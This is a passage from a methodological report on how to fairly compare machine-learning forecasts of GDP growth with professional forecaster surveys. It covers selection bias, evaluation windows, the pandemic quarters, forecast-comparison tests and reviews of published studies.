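Selection can also happen within a single model. Gradient boosting requires choosing the tree depth, the step size and the number of repetitions. Trying four depths, four step sizes and five numbers of repetitions produces 80 versions. If all 80 are equally good and chance moves each one's measured RMSE independently by about 2 percent, the best will look about 5 percent better than it is. Real versions resemble each other, so this exaggeration is smaller in practice, but published leads over the survey are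 often only a few percent.

A researcher who picks the version with the lowest RMSE on the evaluation quarters has used those outcomes for training, even if the model was never fitted to them. Tuning has to use separate, earlier quarters. For an evaluation that starts in 2007, the researcher could train all 80 versions on data up to 1999, compare them on 2000–2006, retrain the best one on everything up to 2006 and then forecast 2007. Shuffling the quarters before splitting them, as is usual in other uses of machine learning, would let the model train on 2005 to predict 2003.

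A subtler leak, through the choice of predictors, is harder to prevent. A modeller working today may include credit spreads because they know that credit conditions mattered in 2008, which the panelists of 2007 didn't know.

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a neural network's initial weights. Training the same network with another seed gives different forecasts and a different DM statistic, so reporting the best of twenty seeds is the same mistake as reporting the best of twenty models. Averaging the forecasts over seeds is legitimate and usually helps. Suppose a single network has an RMSE of 2 points, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds. The variation across seeds then contributes 0.25 to the network's MSE of 4. Averaging twenty networks reduces that contribution to 0.0125, and the RMSE falls to 1.94.

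### What to fix in advance

Nearly all of these problems shrink if the researcher writes down the following before calculating any errors on the evaluation quarters:

- the one comparison that counts, with its model, horizon, loss and GDP release, and a full list of the secondary ones
- the evaluation window, since searching over sample splits is another form of data mining
- the data vintages, the predictors, the type of estimation window and how often the model retrains
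- the settings to try and the earlier quarters that will decide between them
- the number of seeds, and the rule for averaging them
- the version of the test, whether it is one-sided, its bandwidth, and the correction for multiple comparisons

For past quarters, readers have to trust that the outcomes did not influence how the researcher trained or selected the model, because those outcomes were already public. Posting forecasts before each GDP release removes that doubt, but a comparison that starts with the February 2027 survey will not have forty current-quarter forecasts until November 2036.

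## How can the evaluation window decide the winner?

Some quarters are much harder to forecast than others, so a forecaster's RMSE depends on the quarters it covers. The most obvious mistake is to compare a model's RMSE from one period with the survey's published RMSE from another.

Suppose two forecasters are equally good. Each has an RMSE of 1.5 points in calm quarters and 4 points in recessions. One paper scores the first forecaster over 40 quarters, six of them in recession:

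RMSE = √[(34 × 1.5² + 6 × 4²) ÷ 40] = 2.08

Another paper scores the second over a calm decade and reports 1.5. The second forecaster looks 28 percent better, and only the dates differ.

The periods researchers have used differ enough in their share of recession quarters to affect the comparison. Stark scored the survey over 1985–2007, when 8 of the 92 quarters were in recession. In 2007–2016, one of the decades that Coroneo and Iacone examined, 7 of the 40 quarters were. A forecaster with the errors above would have an RMSE of 1.86 in the first period and 2.16 in the second. Comparing a model's RMSE for 2007–2016 with Stark's figure for the survey would therefore put the model at a 16 percent disadvantage.

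Both sets of forecasts therefore need to cover the same quarters at the same horizon. If one set has no forecast for a quarter, the researcher has to drop that quarter from both and find out why the forecast is missing. A consultancy that skipped a survey round because it found the outlook too uncertain probably avoided a large error. The quarters covered also change with the horizon. The surveys of 2007–2016 forecast the quarters of 2007–2016 at the shortest horizon but those of 2008–2017 at the longest, so two rows of the same table can cover different shares of a recession.

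### One quarter in forty

Even when two forecasters are compared over the same window, a single quarter can decide which one wins. Suppose one forecaster has an RMSE of 1.5 and an MAE of 1.2 over 39 quarters, then misses the fortieth by 10 points. The RMSE rises 44 percent, to 2.17, and the MAE rises 18 percent, to 1.42.

Misses of that size happened in 2020. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) gave a median growth forecast of 1.7 percent for the first quarter. Lockdowns began in March, and in June the Philadelphia Fed put that quarter's growth at −5.1 percent. Its *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) forecast −32.2 percent for the second quarter, and the first published figure was −32.9 percent, according to Reuters (2020). Its *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) forecast 19.1 percent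 for the third quarter, and the government's first estimate was 33.1 percent.

| Survey round | Quarter forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 2020 Q1 | 1.7 | −5.1 | −6.8 |
| May 2020 | 2020 Q2 | −32.2 | −32.9 | −0.7 |
| August 2020 | 2020 Q3 | 19.1 | 33.1 | 14.0 |

The panel's forecast for the second quarter of 2020, when GDP had its deepest fall on record, was one of its better ones. By the May deadline, much of the economy had visibly shut, and the panelists had the job figures for April. They did not foresee how quickly GDP would rebound.

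If the survey has an RMSE of 1.5 and an MAE of 1.2 over 37 ordinary quarters, adding its errors from the first three quarters of 2020 raises the RMSE to 2.86 and the MAE to 1.65. The third quarter of 2020 alone accounts for 60 percent of the total squared error. A model could have an RMSE of 1.2 in the ordinary quarters, a fifth lower than the survey's, and still lose over the whole window. If it matches the survey in the first two quarters of 2020 but misses the third by 16 points instead of 14, its RMSE over all 40 quarters is 2.98.

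At longer horizons, 2020 accounts for almost all of the average squared error. In February the panel expected growth of 2.0 percent for the year, so its forecast for the second quarter was probably close to that and missed by about 35 percentage points. In May it forecast 10.6 percent for the third quarter and missed by 22.5 points. If the survey's RMSE for the quarter after the survey is 2 in ordinary times, adding 2020 raises it to about 7, and these two quarters account for 90 percent of the squared error.

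These quarters also favor some kinds of model. From 1959 to 2019, the largest quarterly fall in GDP was about 8 or 9 percent at an annual rate. A random forest can't predict values outside the range of its training data, so it was bound to miss the second quarter of 2020 by about 24 percentage points. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, a study of British data, notes that random forests with a linear part don't have this limit.

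If the evaluation window includes the second and third quarters of 2020, those two quarters alone can make two papers rank the same forecasters differently, because one uses annual growth rates and the other quarterly rates. An annual-rate error is normally about four times the quarterly one, but compounding lowers that ratio for large falls and raises it for large rises. A forecast of 2 percent annual growth for the second quarter was wrong by 35 percentage points at an annual rate and by 10 at a quarterly rate, a ratio of 3.5. For a forecast of 3 percent for the third quarter, the errors were 30 and 6.7 points, a ratio of 4.5. Annual rates therefore give more weight to missing the rebound, relative to missing the fall, than quarterly rates do.

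### Dropping the pandemic

Many researchers leave 2020 out, which is reasonable. Nobody builds a GDP model to predict lockdowns, and an average in which one of 40 quarters has 60 percent of the weight is a poor measure of accuracy in the other 39. But forecasts are most useful when the economy does something unusual. Panelists, unlike a random forest, can read the news, and spring 2020 is probably the clearest example of that advantage, so leaving it out removes evidence for the survey.

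Any selection of quarters by how they turned out is also open to a statistical objection. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by Lerch and colleagues, deals with the public habit of judging forecasters only after a disaster. If only disasters count, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." Leaving disasters out rewards forecasters who never predict them.

The example used earlier to compare means and medians shows both effects. Growth has a 10 percent chance of being −5 percent and a 30 percent chance each of being 2, 3 or 4. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 2.2. These are the expected RMSEs of three forecasters who give the same number every quarter:

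| Forecast | Recessions only | Other quarters only | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 percent | 7.20 | 1.14 | 2.52 |
| 3 percent | 8.00 | 0.82 | 2.65 |
| −5 percent | 0.00 | 8.04 | 7.63 |

The forecaster who correctly allows for the risk of recession ranks first over all quarters. During recessions, that forecaster ranks second, behind the permanent pessimist, and in all other quarters second behind the forecaster who ignores the risk.

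Dropping 2020 probably doesn't distort the comparison much. The distortion depends on how far a good forecaster would have lowered the forecast to allow for the collapse. If a 35-point collapse had a 1 in 250 chance each quarter, the right allowance was 0.14 points, which hardly affects anyone's RMSE in the remaining quarters. Dropping every recession distorts the comparison much more, because recessions are common enough that a sensible forecast does allow for them.

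Removing quarters also leaves a gap in the series. The Diebold-Mariano test pairs each quarter's loss differential with the previous quarter's, so if the researcher cuts 2020 from the data, the software will treat the last quarter of 2019 and the first quarter of 2021 as consecutive. The pandemic quarters also remain in the training data unless the researcher removes them there.

It seems best to report both the RMSE and the MAE, with and without 2020, and to say beforehand whether the main result includes that year. Including 2020 matters only if it changes the winner, and in that case the reader should know that three quarterly observations decided the result.

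### Recessions and calm spells

Ordinary recessions have a similar but milder effect. Siliverstovs (2019), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, reran a published forecasting model for US GDP over 1985–2011. The model is a regression on 12 monthly indicators that uses Bayesian methods to shrink its coefficients. The study compares it with an autoregression with two lags rather than with a survey. It uses real-time data vintages and scores the forecasts against the second GDP release. Of the 107 quarters, 14 were in recession.

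| Time of forecast | Forecaster | RMSE, all quarters | RMSE, expansions | RMSE, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the second month | Autoregression | 2.10 | 1.71 | 3.80 |
| | Model | 1.83 | 1.68 | 2.63 |
| Early in the third month | Autoregression | 2.08 | 1.69 | 3.75 |
| | Model | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.59 |

The forecasts from early in the second month are the closest match to the survey's deadline. At that point, the model's RMSE is 13 percent lower than the autoregression's over all quarters, 2 percent lower in expansions and 31 percent lower in recessions. Multiplying the differences in squared error by the number of quarters shows that the 14 recession quarters account for about 93 percent of the model's total gain. For forecasts made a month later, they account for all of it, because the model is slightly worse than the autoregression in expansions.

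Professional forecasters also seem to beat simple benchmarks mainly in recessions. Siliverstovs cites 2013 work by Chauvet and Potter, which covered 1992–2010 and included the Blue Chip survey. In expansions, the professionals and the elaborate models at best roughly matched a two-lag autoregression. Demetrescu and colleagues found much the same for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. If both the model and the survey add accuracy mainly in recessions, a window without a recession gives little evidence about which is better, and results from a window with one recession mostly reflect which did better in that recession.

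*The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (Siliverstovs, 2021) gives a starker example from the euro area. It compares a model that extracts a common factor from five monthly indicators with the historical average of growth, again without a survey. For 2006–2019 the model's mean squared error was 61 percent lower overall but 33 percent higher in expansions. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 raised the historical average's mean squared error in recessions from 2.1 to 24.5 and the model's from 0.6 to 9.0. The forecasts date from just after the end of each quarter and use a single data vintage from November 2020, so they slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

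Siliverstovs concludes that researchers should always report recessions and expansions separately. Separate averages are more informative than a single one, but they run into the forecaster's dilemma, because recession dates sort quarters by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes this point about sorting by outcome in general. If a model correctly puts the risk of recession at one in three and lowers its forecast, that forecast will look bad in the two cases out of three when no recession comes. An autoregression that never predicts recessions avoids these errors. The elaborate models' poor results in expansions may therefore be partly due to the same adjustments that help them in recessions, but the averages alone can't show how much.

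Sorting the quarters by information forecasters had at the time avoids this problem. For example, a researcher could split them by whether unemployment had risen over the three months before the deadline. The groups will match the recession dates less closely, but a good forecaster can then rank first in both.

*The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area* (Profumo, 2018) splits the ECB's surveys at the start of 2008. It compares the panel's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and GDP growth with a no-change forecast and two autoregressions, but not with machine-learning models. Before the crisis, the panel did not generally beat these benchmarks, and some of them seemed to do better. From 2008 to 2012, significant results in the panel's favor were more frequent. The two periods contain only 24 and 20 surveys, though Profumo used fixed-b and fixed-m methods,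 which suit short samples.

### Chinese growth, in calm and in crisis

*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the first study in this report to compare machine learning with a panel of experts. The forecasts are of China's year-on-year GDP growth in the current quarter. Yang, Xu and colleagues trained random forests, boosted trees and other models on about 20 indicators, using an expanding window. They also built "combined" models, which compress the indicators into a few common factors and then train on those.

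The first benchmark was the Langrun forecast, which pools forecasts from Chinese brokerages and research institutes invited by Peking University. From the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2015, the median of the pure machine-learning models had an RMSE of 0.52, against 0.65 for the Langrun average. The combined models did worse than both, at 0.77.

For later years, the comparison was with a poll of 18 chief economists by the Yicai Research Institute. The poll has no figures for most fourth quarters, which leaves 18 forecasts for 2014–2019 and nine for 2020–2022.

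| Median forecast of each group | RMSE, 2014–2019 | RMSE, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure machine learning | 0.19 | 2.35 |
| Combined models | 0.13 | 1.53 |
| Chief economists | 0.17 | 0.48 |

If the evaluation had stopped in 2019, the combined models would have beaten the economists by 24 percent. Over 2014–2023, however, their RMSE was 0.85, compared with 0.32 for the economists. According to the abstract, machine learning had lower errors than the economists, particularly in stable periods. But in 2014–2019, the only pooled forecasts with a lower RMSE than the economists' came from the combined models and some of the averages that include them. The other averages that include them tied with the economists, and the pure machine-learning median was slightly behind. All of these gaps are a few hundredths of a point, in years when Chinese growth barely changed from one quarter to the next.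 The paper also doesn't describe using data vintages.

The gap in 2020–2022 is too large for such details to explain, although nine forecasts from a single pandemic are weak evidence about crises in general. The machine-learning median did well in the previous crisis, with an RMSE of 0.36 in 2008–2010 compared with 0.58 in the rest of 2005–2015. Yang and colleagues suggest that lockdowns affected the economy through a mechanism the models had not learned from earlier crises, while the economists could use their understanding of it. They add that growth went outside the range of the training data, falling from 5.8 percent to −6.9 percent in one quarter.

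Two models based on kernel ridge regression, which can extrapolate, had an RMSE of 0.92 in 2020–2022, the lowest of the individual models but still nearly twice the economists'. Over 2005–2015, the same two models were less accurate than a simple autoregression, so a forecaster choosing a model on its record at the end of 2015 would not have picked either of them.

### Forty-quarter windows, one after another

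Chu and Qureshi (2021), in the working paper *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods …*, repeated their comparison of forecasts of American GDP growth on 142 overlapping samples of 100 quarters, each starting one quarter after the last. Within each sample, they trained and tuned the models on a rolling window of 60 quarters and scored the forecasts for the remaining quarters. Each RMSE therefore covers about 40 forecasts, as many as a typical comparison with the survey. They did not include the survey as a benchmark, and they used revised data from the January 2021 edition of FRED-QD.

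The RMSEs moved a lot from sample to sample, more at long horizons than at short ones, and jumped when the pandemic entered. The order of the models changed as well, and it depended on the predictors:

| Predictors | Best one quarter ahead | Best further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 224 series | Random forest and lasso | Random forest |
| Nine strong series | Ridge regression and lasso | Random forest and a regression on a few components |
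| The nine plus a business-conditions index | Lasso and a regression on a few components | A simple regression on monthly data |

The lasso is a linear regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. An LSTM, a type of neural network, did worst with the 224 series, but with the nine series it had the lowest errors in several of the samples that ended between 2009 and 2019. A researcher who happened to use one of those samples could have published the LSTM as the winner.

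The 142 samples overlap, so they provide less evidence than 142 independent samples would. At the shortest horizon, neighbouring samples share 39 of their 40 forecasts, and all 142 together use about 180 forecasts, enough for four and a half separate windows. The choice of the nine strong predictors may also introduce some look-ahead bias, since the paper lists a single selection for the whole period.

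Chu and Qureshi relied on graphs instead of significance tests. They argued that most tests assume a stable and weakly dependent process, which GDP growth may not be. This reason isn't very convincing, because the Diebold-Mariano test needs the loss differential to be stable, not GDP growth itself. Without a test, it's hard to tell which changes in the ranking are due to more than luck.

### A chart that contains every window

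The most useful remedy is also the simplest. Add up the loss differentials from the first quarter onward and plot the running total:

height at quarter t = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ

The line rises in quarters when the model does better and falls when the survey does. A steady slope means a small, regular advantage, a flat stretch means the two are about equally accurate, and a jump means one quarter made a large difference. Siliverstovs, who notes that such charts are still rare in macroeconomics, found that the lines for American GDP were roughly flat in expansions and jumped in recessions.

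The average differential for any window is the change in the line's height divided by the number of quarters, so a reader can check every start and end date from one chart. Suppose a model gains 0.5 on the survey in each calm quarter and loses 4 in each recession quarter. The evaluation window has 20 calm quarters, then six recession quarters, then 14 calm quarters. The line climbs to 10, drops to −14 and recovers to −7.

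| Evaluation window | Change in height | Average differential | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 quarters | −7 | −0.18 | Survey |
| First 20 | 10 | 0.50 | Model |
| Last 20 | −17 | −0.85 | Survey |
| Last 14 | 7 | 0.50 | Model |

A similar effect may explain why Goulet Coulombe's results differ before and after the pandemic, and why the survey's record varies from decade to decade.

### Testing whether the lead changes hands

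A random series also produces slopes and jumps when someone adds it up, so the chart needs a test to go with it. Giacomini and Rossi proposed two in 2010, in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. Their fluctuation test calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic for every stretch of m neighbouring quarters:

F = average differential over the m quarters ÷ √(long-run variance ÷ m)

It then takes the largest of these statistics in absolute value. Because the largest of many statistics often exceeds 1.96 by chance, the critical value is higher, about 3.0 for a 5 percent test when m is 30 percent of the evaluation window. A rejection means the two sets of forecasts were not equally accurate throughout, and a plot of F shows when one of them was more accurate. Their one-time reversal test checks for a single lasting change in which set is more accurate and estimates the date of that change.

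These tests can detect changes in relative accuracy that an average hides. If the model leads for five years and the survey leads by as much for the next five, the average differential is zero and the ordinary test finds no difference. In a review of forecasting in unstable conditions, Rossi argues that local measures of accuracy suit such cases better than averages do. Rossi adds that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change, so researchers should examine the forecasts themselves.

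With 40 quarters, though, the fluctuation test asks for a great deal. At 30 percent, m is 12 quarters. In the earlier worked case, where the long-run variance was 6.4, the average differential over those three years would have to reach:

3.0 × √(6.4 ÷ 12) = 2.2

The survey's mean squared error in that case was 2.00. Even a model with perfect forecasts would lead by only 2.00 per quarter on average, so it could not pass the test unless the survey did worse than usual in those years. Including 2020 makes passing even harder. If the survey misses one quarter by 14 points and the model misses it by 10, the differential in squared error for that quarter is 96. If the differentials in the other quarters are about 2 in size, the variance across all quarters rises to almost 230 and the required lead to about 13.

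The length of the stretch is another choice that a researcher can make after seeing the results. An R function by Krueger accepts lengths from 10 to 90 percent of the evaluation window, in steps of 10. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural breaks to the average loss differential. Those tests search over possible break dates, but they only detect changes in relative accuracy, not a lead that stays the same in every quarter.

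### Choosing the split after seeing the result

A researcher with data from 1959 to 2026 has to decide where training stops and evaluation begins. The survey's forecasts go back to 1968, so a paper could defensibly start its evaluation in 1985, 1990 or 2007. Trying several start dates and reporting only the best result is data mining. Hansen and Timmermann report that for simple linear regressions, this can raise the rate of false rejections, and so of false wins, from 5 percent to more than 20 percent.

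Trying several start dates is most dangerous when some of the evaluation windows are short. If the loss differentials are independent, the test statistics for the last 40 quarters and the last 30 have a correlation of √(30 ÷ 40), or 0.87. For the last 20 and the last 10, the correlation is only 0.71. Moving the start date by ten quarters therefore gives a more independent result when the window is short. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found that false rejections are most likely with short evaluation windows and that power is greatest with long ones. They propose a test whose critical value accounts for a search over many split points. In their applications to stock returns and inflation, the conclusion could depend critically on the split.

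A researcher may also be tempted to choose the rolling estimation window length that favors the model, a choice that doesn't affect the survey's forecasts. A model trained on the latest 60 quarters may beat the survey when the same model trained on 100 doesn't. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, point out that using one arbitrary length can miss real predictive ability, while trying several with ordinary tests amounts to data snooping. They propose evaluating the model over a wide range of lengths, with critical values that account for the whole range, and they applied this method to exchange rates. A researcher comparing a model with the survey could at least report the relative RMSE for every length from, say, 60 to 120 quarters, which takes little more than computer time.

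## What have studies of machine learning against the survey found?

Goulet Coulombe's *LGB+* paper of May 2026 compares eight machine-learning models with the survey on forecasts of US GDP growth. The survey was more accurate than nearly all of the models from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, but less accurate than nearly all of them from the start of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025.

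The paper gives every RMSE relative to a four-lag autoregression. The table shows each ratio divided by the survey's ratio, so a figure below 1 means the model had a lower RMSE than the survey. The last row is still relative to the autoregression.

| RMSE relative to the survey | 2007–2019, 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 4 ahead | 2022–2025, 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
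| Ridge regression | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Plain boosted trees | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| LGB+ | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| LGB+, alternating version | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
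| TabPFN | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| *Survey relative to the autoregression* | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 0.76 |

Kernel ridge regression forecasts growth by measuring how similar today's predictors are to those of each past quarter, which lets it fit nonlinear relationships. The alternating version of LGB+ adds linear corrections on a fixed schedule instead of choosing between a linear correction and a tree each time.

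Only three of the 24 ratios for 2007–2019 are below 1, meaning the model had a smaller error than the survey, and two more are ties. The best result is for kernel ridge regression one quarter ahead. Its RMSE was 0.84 of the autoregression's, compared with 0.90 for the survey, so its RMSE was 7 percent lower than the survey's. Its MAE was 4 percent lower. Two quarters ahead, the same model's error was 12 percent higher than the survey's.

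For 2022–2025, the models had a lower RMSE than the survey in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ridge regression had the lowest RMSE one and two quarters ahead, 21 and 29 percent below the survey's, and TabPFN had the lowest four quarters ahead, 30 percent below. On MAE, the models beat the survey in 16 of 24 comparisons. TabPFN and the main version of LGB+ beat the survey on both measures at all three horizons.

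These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the later period has only 13 quarters and every ratio in a column uses the same survey errors. One large error by the panel therefore improves all eight ratios at once. The survey was also a weak benchmark. One and two quarters ahead, it did worse than the autoregression, as did every model except ridge regression. Ridge regression is linear, so the best short-horizon results of these years did not come from modelling curves and interactions, the usual argument for machine learning.

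Goulet Coulombe describes the survey's post-pandemic performance as solid for everything except inflation, and notes that only the survey did not predict a recession after the interest-rate rises of 2022. For GDP, the relative errors support "solid" only at four quarters ahead. Panelists can be right that there will be no recession and still make large errors in forecasting growth.

Neither period includes 2020 or 2021, when reading the news should have helped the panel most. The Chinese study described earlier included those years, and the economists' forecasts in it were far more accurate than the models'.

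### Which survey forecast did the models face?

A mismatch in dates could explain a lead as small as 7 percent. Goulet Coulombe doesn't say which survey forecast counts as one quarter ahead, or which edition of FRED-QD supplied the data. The models receive 37 slowly published series, such as output and productivity, with an extra quarter's delay, which is the pseudo-real-time shortcut described earlier.

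The delay implies a forecast made just after a quarter ends, when a forecaster has the whole quarter's interest rates and unemployment but not its GDP. The nearest survey deadlines are about seven weeks earlier and about six weeks later. The models had newer data than the panel if they were compared with the earlier round's forecast for the following quarter, and older data if they were compared with the later round's forecast for its own quarter.

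The unemployment results are weak evidence for the first pairing. One quarter ahead in 2007–2019, the survey's RMSE for unemployment was 7 percent higher than the autoregression's. Panelists forecasting the current quarter usually know its first month of unemployment, which gave them a large lead over simple quarterly benchmarks in Stark's results. The survey's higher RMSE would therefore be surprising if the panelists were forecasting the current quarter, and less surprising if they were forecasting a quarter that hadn't started. The evidence is weak because the two sets of results cover different periods and use different benchmarks.

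*Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (Fen and Undavia, 2022) reports survey RMSEs of 1.86 for the nearest quarter and 2.11 for the one after, so pairing a model with the survey forecast for the wrong quarter could change the survey's RMSE by about 13 percent. That difference is nearly twice kernel ridge regression's lead and large enough to account for a good part of the short-horizon leads in 2022–2025, though not for those of 21 and 29 percent.

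### A ceiling on the missing test

Goulet Coulombe reports Diebold-Mariano statistics for GDP, but they compare each forecaster, including the survey, with the autoregression, so none of them compares a machine-learning model with the survey.

| Diebold-Mariano statistic against the autoregression | 2007–2019, 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.57 |
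| Ridge regression | 1.48 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.41 | −0.77 | 1.63 |
| TabPFN | 1.24 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Random forest | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | −1.49 | 0.54 |

With 51 quarters, the ordinary 5 percent critical value is about 2.01. Only the survey's forecast four quarters ahead has a Diebold-Mariano statistic above it, and no forecaster came close to beating the autoregression significantly in 2022–2025. One quarter ahead, kernel ridge regression reduced squared error by more than the survey did but has a lower statistic because its gains were less steady.

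The published figures are enough to work out the largest value that a test against the survey could have reached. Express each forecaster's gain as a share of the autoregression's mean squared error. Dividing the gain by the Diebold-Mariano statistic gives its standard error:

kernel ridge: gain = 1 − 0.84² = 0.294, standard error = 0.294 ÷ 1.41 = 0.209

survey: gain = 1 − 0.90² = 0.190, standard error = 0.190 ÷ 1.56 = 0.122

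The average loss differential between the two is 0.294 − 0.190, or 0.104. Its standard error depends on the correlation r between the two estimated gains:

standard error = √(0.209² + 0.122² − 2r × 0.209 × 0.122)

This is smallest when r is 1, where it equals 0.209 − 0.122 = 0.087. If the same method estimates all the variances, the statistic for kernel ridge regression against the survey is therefore at most 0.104 ÷ 0.087, or about 1.2, so the lead isn't significant at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the statistic would be about 0.6.

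The same calculation for TabPFN four quarters ahead in 2022–2025 gives a ceiling of about 1.5 for the statistic, despite the 30 percent lead. For ridge regression one quarter ahead in those years, the ceiling is too high to rule out a significant difference. The statistic would be about 1.4 if the gains were uncorrelated, and would exceed the critical value of 2.18 for 13 quarters if their correlation were above roughly two thirds, which is possible because the autoregression's errors enter both gains. Exceeding the fixed-b critical value of 2.66 would require a correlation of about 0.8. The critical value should be higher still because ridge regression was the best of eight models.

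### Three earlier comparisons

Older studies give some idea of whether the pattern is new. Nyman and Ormerod (2016), in *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, used a random forest with a few financial variables. Loermann and Maas (2019), in *Nowcasting US GDP with artificial neural networks*, used a neural network with data as they stood at the time. Fen and Undavia trained their models on the histories of 50 countries. The table compares their designs with the 2026 study's, but it doesn't list every such comparison.

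| Study | Model | Data | Quarters forecast | Quarters ahead | Measure | Test against the survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyman and Ormerod | Random forest | Mostly unrevised financial series; third GDP estimate as outcome | 1990 Q2–2016 Q2 | 1, 3 and 6 | Adjusted R² | None | Worse than the survey's mean at 1, better at 3 |
| Loermann and Maas | Neural network | Monthly real-time vintages | 1999 Q3–2018 | Current quarter and later | RMSE, MAE | Yes | Lower errors at short horizons, not significant |
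| Fen and Undavia | Recurrent neural network; automated model choice | 2020 vintage, 50 countries | 2008 Q4–2020 Q1 | 1 to 5 | RMSE | Averages only; DM tests compare pooled with US-only training | Behind at 1 to 4, 2 percent ahead at 5 |
| Goulet Coulombe | Eight models | FRED-QD with slow series delayed; vintage not stated | 2007 Q2–2019 Q4 | 1, 2 and 4 | RMSE, MAE | Averages only; DM tests against an AR | Lower RMSE in 3 of 24 cases |
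| Goulet Coulombe | The same eight | The same | 2022 Q1–2025 Q1 | 1, 2 and 4 | RMSE, MAE | Averages only; DM tests against an AR | Lower RMSE in 22 of 24 cases |

### Short horizons

Nyman and Ormerod found that machine learning did not beat the survey one quarter ahead. They regressed actual growth on each set of forecasts and compared the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in growth that the forecasts explain. The survey's mean forecast explained 23 percent over 1990–2016, more than either a random forest or an ordinary regression on the same variables. Both models also had later information than the panelists, because they used market data for the whole of the quarter before the one being forecast, while the panelists answered in the middle of that quarter.

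Fen and Undavia address the shortage of data by pooling 50 countries, which raises the number of training observations from 211 quarters for one country to 2,581. Their only inputs are past GDP growth, consumption growth and unemployment. They tried a recurrent neural network with about 17,000 parameters, which retains information from earlier quarters as it processes the series, and an automated tool that compares many machine-learning models and keeps the best. The tool selected boosted trees for the first three horizons, a random forest for the fourth and a neural network for the fifth.

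| RMSE, 2008 Q4–2020 Q1 | 1 quarter ahead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, US data | 3.46 | 3.37 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Recurrent network, pooled data | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Automated choice, US data | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.45 | 2.92 |
| Automated choice, pooled data | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Two-lag autoregression, US data | 2.53 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.13 |
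| Two-lag autoregression, pooled data | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Survey median | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.65 |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, pooling data across countries cut the recurrent network's RMSE by 32 percent and the automated choice's by 18 percent, but did not improve the autoregression. One would expect this if flexible models suffer most from a lack of data. Foreign data were a surprisingly good substitute for American data, since autoregressions and similar linear models trained on every country except the United States still achieved about 79 percent of the improvement from pooling.

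Even so, the best pooled model was 6 percent behind the survey one quarter ahead, and the recurrent network was 26 percent behind. One feature of the design favors the survey and another favors the models. The five horizons match the survey's five forecasts only if the first is the current quarter, and panelists had job figures for that quarter that the models lacked. But Fen and Undavia trained and scored everything on the 2020 vintage of GDP data, while the panelists had worked from the vintages available at the time. Re-estimating the models on old vintages would have taken about 4,600 training runs at each horizon instead of 100, and old vintages for many of the other countries are hard or impossible to find.

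Loermann and Maas did use old vintages. Their data come from FRED-MD, the monthly counterpart of FRED-QD. It has 134 series, and its archived vintages start in August 1999. For each quarter, they first use stepwise regression to discard predictors that aren't significant. They then choose the number of layers and units by cross-validation and train the chosen network from 100 random starting points. The forecast is the most common value among the 100 results, so it doesn't depend on one lucky starting point.

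The network had a lower RMSE and MAE than the survey for the current quarter and at short horizons. The differences were not significant, and Loermann and Maas conclude only that the network is at least as good as the survey. The network significantly outperformed a dynamic factor model, a standard central-bank method that summarizes many monthly series in a few common factors.

The network may beat the survey because it uses later data. Its data run to the end of the quarter's second month, about two weeks after the Philadelphia Fed publishes the survey and even longer after panelists submit their answers. By then the first month's figures for prices, industrial production and housing starts are out. In the real-time study by Siliverstovs described earlier, moving the forecast date from early in the second month to early in the third cut the model's RMSE by about 8 percent.

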